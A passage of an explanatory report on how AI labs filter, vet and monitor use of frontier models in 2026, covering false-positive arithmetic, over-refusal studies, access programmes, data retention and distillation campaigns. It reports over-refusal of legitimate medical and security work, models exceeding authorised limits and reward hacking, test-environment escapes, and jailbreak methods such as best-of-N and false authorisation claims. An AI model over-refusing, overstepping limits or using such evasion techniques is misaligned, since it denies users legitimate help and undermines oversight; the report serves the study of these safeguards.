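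| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block here is an error |

The second row shows that "false positive" can mean two things. Blocking a penetration tester who has the owner's consent is a false positive by the ordinary definition, because the request is harmless, but by Anthropic's definition the classifier worked as intended. A lab could therefore report very few false positives while shutting out a whole lawful profession. The statement that biology blocks are now among the most accurate has the same limitation, because Fable still deliberately blocks a large share of professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design.

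A new model starts with a wide margin partly because narrowing it is slow. For the biology update in August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. This took several weeks, while the model was already on sale. Launching before the update was finished helped programmers who never ask about biology much more than it helped biologists, although biologists could still use the older models.

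The margin can also grow after launch. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters, and their report led to the government order that took the model offline. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. By Anthropic's account, programmers lost some help so that the company could block a technique that gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. That loss is hard to justify by the effect on attackers alone, but the new classifier also helped get the model back to its users.

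Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak for its cyber filters. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic accepts that it probably can't rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice an attacker in time.

### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

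When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter are harmless. For example, a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, so it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
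| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The filter blocks about 5,100 requests, but only 99 of them, or about 2%, are harmful. Improving the catch rate would barely change this, because the filter misses only one harmful request. If the lab instead cuts the rate of wrong flags tenfold, to 0.05% of harmless requests, the filter still blocks about 500 harmless requests, and only about one block in six is correct.

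The filter may still be worth using. If each wrong block costs the user $5 in lost time, the 5,000 wrong blocks cost $25,000, or about $250 for each harmful request the filter stops. That is cheap if one of those requests would have led to a serious attack that no other model could have helped carry out.

The average rate of wrong blocks also doesn't show which users are affected. If 20,000 of the million requests come from biologists and all the wrong blocks fall on them, the filter wrongly blocks a quarter of their requests and none of anyone else's. The service can still truthfully report that it wrongly blocks half a percent of harmless requests.

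The unit of counting matters as well. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests, the chance that a session of 30 requests contains at least one block is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

For a coding agent that makes 300 requests per job, the chance of at least one block is about 26%. This assumes that blocks are independent, but in practice they cluster, because a passage that triggers a classifier stays in the conversation. For a given average rate, clustering means fewer sessions contain a block, but those that do contain several. A filter's rate per session can still look much worse than its rate per request, so comparing the two is misleading.

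### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has reported how often Fable's filters react at four points since June:

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback, Fable 5 at launch |
| August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products, compared with the earlier Fable 5 filter |
| September | 85% fewer for medical or biology questions; roughly 60% fewer per session for cybersecurity, for some users | Interventions after the release of Fable 5.1, as reported by Axios |
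| November | About 55% fewer overall; cybersecurity about 60% fewer, biology about 40% fewer | Blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 in three of Anthropic's products, compared with Fable 5.1, as reported by Help Net Security |

The 85% and 40% cuts can't be multiplied to get a total reduction in biology blocks, because they have different baselines, cover different products and count different things. The 85% from September may also be the August figure repeated. The mix of requests may have changed too, since people whose questions kept getting blocked had a reason to stop asking them.

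Only the June figure is a rate, and it measures the share of sessions that had a fallback, whether or not the fallback was a mistake. If sessions had averaged 30 requests and blocks had been independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.17% of requests. That would be roughly three times the rate of the narrow weapons filter on Sonnet 4.5, a modest increase for a filter that also covered hacking and nearly all of biology.

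Anthropic measured these reductions itself and has a commercial interest in them, though they are consistent with the changes it says it made. It also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that the classifiers became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just looser.

### What users and outside testers found

Users who asked about biology were the most affected at launch. One posted a screenshot of Fable declining to answer "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told the newspaper that Fable refused every query he tried, including the word "hello". He suspected his history of biology chats was the cause. This is plausible, since the classifiers also check Claude's memory, but nobody appears to have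 confirmed it.

The question "What is protein?" also triggered a switch to the weaker model when a journalist asked it the day after launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Other users reported that their sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

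Anecdotes like these are weak evidence of how often filters block harmless requests, because people rarely post screenshots of questions that worked. Outside tests are more informative. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from two firms that test AI models. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions.

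Filters also block harmless medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable refused 1,115 of the 1,122 problems (99.4%) in RareBench, a test of rare disease diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 completed the whole set and ranked the correct disease first in 21% to 28% of cases. On another medical test, the filter blocked 305 of Fable's answers, 39 of which already contained substantial clinical reasoning. The testers had expected Opus 4.8 to take over after a refusal, but it never did in 1,945 refusals, presumably because they had not set up the API's optional fallback.

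The test dates from July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, so it does not describe the current Fable. It still shows that an average may not reflect a specialist's experience. Anthropic's claim that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback can be true even if a doctor who works on rare diseases found Fable useless.

Filters affected programmers less often, but still more often than the average suggests. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer. Of 801 trials with Fable 5, 27.6% contained at least one answer from the fallback model. Anthropic's own figure for this benchmark was 20.9%. The difference may come from the test setup, and both figures are far above 5%. An agent makes many requests in one trial, so it has many chances to trip a filter. The fallback model answered 29.9%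 of all requests. That is higher than the share of trials affected, which suggests that after a block, an agent often stayed on the older model for much of a long job. However, benchmark tasks are not ordinary work, and some of the blocked ones may have involved security techniques that Anthropic means to block.

### How OpenAI's filters differ

OpenAI also checks requests in two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documents from 2025, report that a fast classifier first decides whether a text is related to biology, and that only related text goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute, to be checked for danger. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get harmful content past the safeguards. OpenAI's design should not block a request for its topic alone, whereas with Fable 5 at launch the topic was very nearly enough to get a request blocked.

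The two companies also handle blocked requests differently. A Fable user normally gets an answer from a weaker model, while a GPT-6 Astra task running through the API stops. An evaluator may prefer a stopped task to results that mix two models, but most people asking a question would rather have some answer.

There is little evidence on which lab's filters make more mistakes. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable's were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and GPT-5 attempted the rare-disease problems, which fits this view. But GPT-5 came out in 2025 and is weaker than Fable, so it needed less protection. OpenAI has since tightened its cyber filters with GPT-6.2 Astra, and testing that model might give quite different results.

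### Refusals in defensive security work

Cautious safeguards are most likely to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences against jailbreaks on two sets of safe prompts. Refusals were consistently more frequent on the set with more ambiguous prompts, and one defence fully refused over half of that set when it protected Google's Gemma model. The same defence could behave very differently on different models, so a lab cannot predict from the method alone how many harmless requests it will block.

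*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI, provides the best measurement of the problem in security work. It covers 2,390 requests that student teams sent to language models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. All the requests served a legitimate defence, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

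The models refused some of the most urgent requests, including 43.8% of those about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest, but such words only partly explain the refusals. A predictor that used only attack-related words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance at predicting refusals, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole text did well. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

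The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that said the sender was on the defending team or had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Students may have added these statements mainly to riskier requests, which could explain the difference. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and sent the requests again. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to account for most of the difference.

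The study tested models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3) and measured the models' own refusals, not blocks by separate classifiers. It also counted vague answers without usable detail as refusals, which raises the total. The Claude model refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, but these differences are weak evidence about the companies' current products. Anthropic now lists malware analysis and defensive configuration among the things Fable should allow. Finding out whether Fable does so in practice would take a new test with the same kind of requests.

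Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account. But attackers often begin a jailbreak by falsely claiming to be defenders, so a model that became more helpful in response to such claims would be easy to fool.

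## Vetting, monitoring and data retention as conditions of access

A lab can ask users for a passport, a company registration or proof of past security work before it grants them any access. In trusted access programmes, labs use this evidence to decide how much help an account gets with risky subjects. They also monitor the approved accounts, because a vetted user may turn out to be dishonest or have their password stolen.

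### Checking the person instead of the request

Suppose that one in 50 requests for a working exploit comes from an attacker, and that the wording gives no clue which one. A filter can then only block all 50 or allow all 50. If the lab vets the senders instead, and approves 95% of the honest ones but only 5% of the attackers, the attackers' share of the requests from approved users becomes

(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

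or about one request in 930, provided that everyone sends equally many. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many attackers pass. If half of them do, their share only falls from 2% to about 1%.

Vetting doesn't stop an attacker who steals an approved account, so the programmes also set rules about logins and devices.

Labs can also use what they know about a person to tighten limits. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An honest researcher whom OpenAI flags by mistake would get a less helpful model than other customers.

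### From Project Glasswing to three levels of access

Anthropic first offered Mythos to the partners in Project Glasswing, who had received Mythos Preview in April when the company withheld it from general sale. The group had roughly 50 members, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), an analysis for business customers. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Many were companies or nonprofits that maintain code other organisations rely on, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. That choice made sense for security because a repair to shared code protects everyone who uses it, including people who could never have joined the group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company would next prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of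 critical open-source software and safety testers.

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, a free scheme that loosened the cyber filters on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level of access. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention.

On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and included Mythos in all of them. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. (A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses.) Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and networks that move money between banks. Glasswing members moved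 to this top tier without a new review for current models.

The change widened access to Mythos well beyond the partners who had it in June. Independent researchers with a paid Claude subscription can now apply for Defense Access and get Mythos 5.2, though those on the cheapest plan must buy extra credits to run it.

### What an applicant has to prove

A small penetration-testing firm that wants help writing exploits needs Red Team Access. Under the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its application would go roughly like this:

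1. An owner or administrator applies once for the whole firm, from an Enterprise or API account. They verify their own identity and give the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
2. They describe what the team does and how it will use Claude.
3. They attest that the firm has certain protections in place: logins that resist phishing, access keys replaced at least every seven days, company email accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks.
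4. They show that the firm really does this work. A recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue is enough, as is a recognised testing accreditation. A firm with nothing of this kind needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
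5. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is making reviews slower. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits.
6. After approval, an administrator turns access on for a particular workspace and adds up to 75 people from the team named in the application. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

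Anthropic accepts the firm's own statement about its protections, but it prefers evidence of the firm's work that it can check independently, such as a public registry. An individual applying for Defense Access has less to do. They need a physical government photo ID and must describe their security work, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Approved users still face limits. In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology filters remain fully on. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block permitted work while it improves them.

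The limit on client work matters more to a testing firm, because approval covers only the firm's own code and systems and its business is testing other people's. The firm has to apply again for each service it sells. Anthropic currently approves services in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished work, and some defensive products that hide the model's raw output. Companies can't yet apply to sell products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI lets approved security companies build its cyber models into products for their clients through a partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

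Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can keep using the ordinary models and apply again after seven days. Neither rule is unusual for a commercial service, but a firm that reorganises its work around Mythos depends on Anthropic's continuing approval as well as its servers, and a mistaken suspension could interrupt work for a client.

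### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the labs' models. OpenAI responded by splitting Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models without the usual cyber classifiers, for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red offers the specially trained Cyber models, for authorised attack testing and advanced vulnerability research. Both levels are open to individuals and organisations, so an independent researcher can apply to OpenAI for help with exploits that Anthropic reserves for organisations.

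OpenAI checks identity, restricts use, monitors accounts and requires legal attestations, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present at login.

OpenAI tested what each level unlocks with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login:

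| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests because it only removes the classifiers around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still leads it to refuse. To change that, OpenAI had to train separate models for Red. The test left out the everyday defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the 2% figure does not measure how useful Blue is for them.

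OpenAI designed and ran the test, and TechRadar could not verify the results. The test also measures whether a model responds, not how good the response is. In another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI thinks the reason is that GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Blue closes the gap that left Hugging Face's responders without a frontier model during the July attack. But it does so only for companies that join before they need it. Even a two-day review, the quickest Anthropic aims for, is too slow for a company with an intruder already in its systems.

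Shao reports that Google runs the Fairwind Program for vetted users of Gemini 4 Argon. In biology, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives researchers advanced use of Mythos.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval gives | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for defensive security work | Identity check and secure login |
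| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | The same models for authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Proof of attack-testing work; at most 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | The same models for authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Review in collaboration with the US government; at most 25 users |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science researchers | Advanced biology work with Mythos | Vetting separate from the cyber programme |
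| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | General models without the cyber classifiers | Identity check; hardware keys for individuals |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Cyber models trained to refuse less | Separate approval for advanced authorised work |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Life-science customers | A separate model for the life sciences | Approval by OpenAI |
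| Fairwind (Google) | Cyber defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Vetting by Google |

### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of vetting

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to its first Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, it also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Red, according to NDTV. OpenAI rates the new model Critical in cybersecurity, one level above its predecessor.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. A similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits. These results explain why defenders want the model and why OpenAI is careful about who gets it.

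GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. That is two and a half times the price of Mythos 5.2, which costs the same as Fable 5.2. The Vanguard USA, a news site that drew on reports by TechCrunch and CyberScoop, put the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million. To repeat it, a small team would need funding on that scale as well as approval.

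Red customers can also lose track of which model they are using. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* describes a model name that stands for the company's most advanced cyber models and had GPT-5.6-Cyber as its default version. Using that name saves developers work when OpenAI releases a better model, but anyone comparing results over time needs to record the version behind it.

*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, after the summer's escapes from test environments, OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about what the user intends and less prone to reward hacking (getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task). According to C5N, the model exceeded its authorised limits in 0.07% of test runs without prior instructions, or about one in 1,400, compared with 5.51%, or one in 18, for its predecessor.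 With safety protocols switched on, it stayed within those limits in every run. An outside tester considered GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra.

This is a large improvement if it holds outside the test. A security team that ran 1,000 jobs a week could still expect the model to overstep about every ten days if the jobs resembled the test and the team gave the model no instructions about scope. Astra behaved well in OpenAI's own tests but not in all of AISI's simulations, so the rate in real use could be higher. Because vetting can't prevent such cases, OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, along with stricter account security.

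### Why Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days

Monitoring works better when the lab retains past prompts and can examine them together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Each may look like an oddly worded question on its own, but hundreds from one account in one afternoon are plainly an attack. Spying and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot, because the attacker may divide the work into ordinary-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts.

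Data retention also helps detect stolen logins. If someone uses an accounting firm's key to request exploits, the best warning sign is the change from the firm's usual requests, which a system can't detect if it deletes each request immediately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of this year's misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials.

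A lab could store only a risk score for each request and still catch some repeated attempts. If it keeps the full text, it can also search recent traffic for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. This is a good reason to keep text for some time, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right length. Anthropic's explanation contains no figures on how many more attacks a 30-day window catches than a shorter one.

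The rule began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It changed nothing for consumer subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But businesses with zero data retention would now have their prompts and answers, which nobody had stored before, held by Anthropic or their cloud provider.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

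The rule overrode existing zero-retention contracts for all traffic on the new models, and Forrester objected that customers could not opt out. Companies with those contracts could keep zero retention by staying with older Claude models, whose terms did not change, but then they could not use Anthropic's best public model.

### What business customers objected to

Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents, market-sensitive figures and reports of side effects. Even one outside reviewer reading one flagged conversation could be a problem for them. Storage was also a problem for Anthropic's customers, who told it that adding another company to those holding their data meant notifying all their own clients and changing contracts.

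Forrester also pointed out that customers depend on Anthropic's safeguards but don't run them or control how strict they are. It noted that the 30-day window matches a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had become closely related concerns. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order covers access to models before release, not customers' prompts. The more ordinary risk is that a company that stores records can face a legal demand for them. It would have little to hand over if it stored nothing.

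Anthropic says that most of the business customers it consulted understood the reason for monitoring, but that many found the storage hard to accept. On 1 September, it responded by announcing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which PYMNTS reported the same day in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

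The new system separates the job of storing the records from the job of searching them. With all its options switched on, it works as follows:

1. A customer's employee sends a request to Claude. The usual classifiers still check it in real time and may block it.
2. The record of the request and the answer goes into the customer's own storage account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
3. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who may open the records and keeps a log of everyone who does.
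4. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen login.
5. If they find something, the alert goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

Anthropic charges nothing for this arrangement, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. An industry group that includes Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and other large US banks helped design it. Eight of the group's members worked out with Anthropic who would hold the data and the keys, what automated systems could review, and when a person could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

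The arrangement is compatible with zero data retention only in that Anthropic itself keeps nothing. The records still exist, and Anthropic's software reads them. This is often enough for a bank, because its rules are mainly about who holds the data and which people see it. It doesn't help a developer who wants nobody to keep the prompts.

It also has a weakness as a safety measure. If a company's own management is behind the misuse, the alert goes to the people responsible. The system is much better suited to catching a thief with a stolen password, a rogue employee or a misbehaving agent inside an honest company. The choice of eligible customers therefore matters, and Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, makes clear that applying does not guarantee access.

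In November, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was an early version and not yet generally available. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary zero data retention for their internal work. Anthropic calls this arrangement temporary and can withdraw it.

This stopgap weakens Anthropic's claim that it needs to store data for a period, because the company is now running its strongest public models without doing so for some customers that objected to the June rule. Anthropic may reasonably consider these customers low-risk, and the real-time filters still apply. In that case, though, the danger depends on the customer as well as the model, which is a reason to decide case by case instead of imposing one rule on every business.

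Everyone in the Cyber Verification Program must also accept data retention, even for models outside the 30-day rule, unless Anthropic has exempted their organisation. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet let people review automated alerts, so its customers can join only with such an exemption. Equally qualified security teams can therefore get different answers if their employers use different cloud companies.

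### OpenAI's storage and the Daybreak data dispute

OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, a month before Anthropic, which also lets customers keep the monitoring data on their own infrastructure, as The Stack reported. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This compromise is convenient for companies that already run large cloud accounts, but less so for a developer who has no staff to review alerts.

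The dispute over Daybreak Blue data was about training. Security teams send unusually sensitive material, including unpatched flaws, and a lab could use their work to improve its next cyber model. OpenAI told customers they can continue to opt out of training on their Daybreak use, according to The Vanguard USA, but this protects only customers who know about the opt-out and use it. Anthropic's stated policy is stricter for business customers, since it says it has never trained on their data without explicit permission and never will.

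### Whom vetting leaves out

The main complaint about these programmes is that they favour large, established and American organisations. Forrester wrote in June that the gap between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity had just widened. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to individuals, which partly answers the complaint, but it still applies to attack testing.

A student learning penetration testing can apply for Defense Access like anyone else, but not for Red Team Access. A university can apply for Red Team Access as an organisation, but a class of beginners doesn't clearly fit any of the applicant types Anthropic describes: in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. A self-employed tester without a registered business is in a similar position. Students and self-employed testers could apply to Daybreak Red instead, which accepts individuals in principle.

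Some of Anthropic's requirements protect against theft, and a small team can meet them cheaply. Others, such as certificates and a record of published work, show that someone is established in the profession. These are imperfect evidence of honesty, because a criminal group could register a company, wait a year and hire certified testers, while an honest beginner has no track record to show. Still, they make fraud slow and expensive, and they give the lab an identifiable person or company to pursue if something goes wrong. Without them, a lab would need another way to tell honest beginners from criminals.

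Nationality matters most clearly at the highest tier, Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every new application together with the US government. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, which even an honest company can't change, and the risk that someone might divert the abilities to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, even if they are large and American.

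The labs' best reply is that people can benefit from a model without having access to it. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. Its project with the security firm Trail of Bits has covered 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them (about 69%). The patches help volunteers who could not have done the work themselves, as well as everyone who uses the software. Anthropic offered qualifying maintainers six months of a high-usage subscription, though Forrester doubted that they had time to deal with the large number of reported flaws.

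Such help makes software safer, but it doesn't give small developers the same freedom as large ones. OpenAI and its partners decide which projects get attention, and a researcher with an unusual idea still needs an account that allows the work. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

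The available admission figures give little indication of how large the bias is. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations. These figures use different units, and neither includes rejected applicants. Neither lab appears to have published approval rates by country or by size of organisation. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether small teams are rejected or see the requirements and never apply.

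## Distillation, competition and scarce computing capacity

A customer who passes every identity check and never asks about viruses or exploits can still collect enough of a model's answers to train a second model to imitate it. This is called distillation. Labs describe it as a safety problem, but it also threatens their income. Some other restrictions in 2026, such as OpenAI's plan to cut off the code editor Cursor, have much less to do with safety.

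### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company has a mediocre language model (the student) and wants it to write software as well as Claude (the teacher). It would go about it roughly like this:

1. It collects a large number of programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with as much of the reasoning behind them as it can get.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
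4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the task and the answer so far. A token assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, while one assigned 50% adds 0.7. Reducing L therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

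The company can also have the student attempt the tasks itself and the teacher grade the attempts. The grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

A lab's best outputs are valuable because good worked examples are expensive to get any other way. At Fable 5.2's prices, a million exchanges with 2,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output each would cost $176,000, far less than paying programmers to write a million worked solutions. The reasoning is worth more than the answer because it can teach a student model to split up a problem and recover from a mistake, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for this purpose, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against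 Claude*.

Distillation is an ordinary method that labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models. In October 2024 OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its API and gave them instructions, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. Labs object when another company distils their models secretly, on a large scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts.

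### The campaigns that labs reported in 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing the Chinese lab DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had found new, disguised methods of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee.

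Anthropic has published the most detail on distillation attacks. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) named three Chinese labs and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, it had named seven labs in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

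| Lab accused | When Anthropic reported it | Period covered | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot (Kimi models) | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
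| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM models) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi (MiMo models) | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

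The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the first period to about 1.6 million in the second. Alibaba may have increased its use, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

SenseTime and MiniMax are the last two companies on the September list, but Anthropic gave no totals for them. It said SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to save customers' prompts and the models' responses.

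Not all of these exchanges became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to build software for its own AI research, and Zhipu used it to judge and clean up examples it already had. The totals are therefore a more reliable measure of unauthorised use than of how much of Claude's ability anyone copied.

Anthropic linked accounts to labs by comparing IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. In the February cases, it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their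 own platforms.

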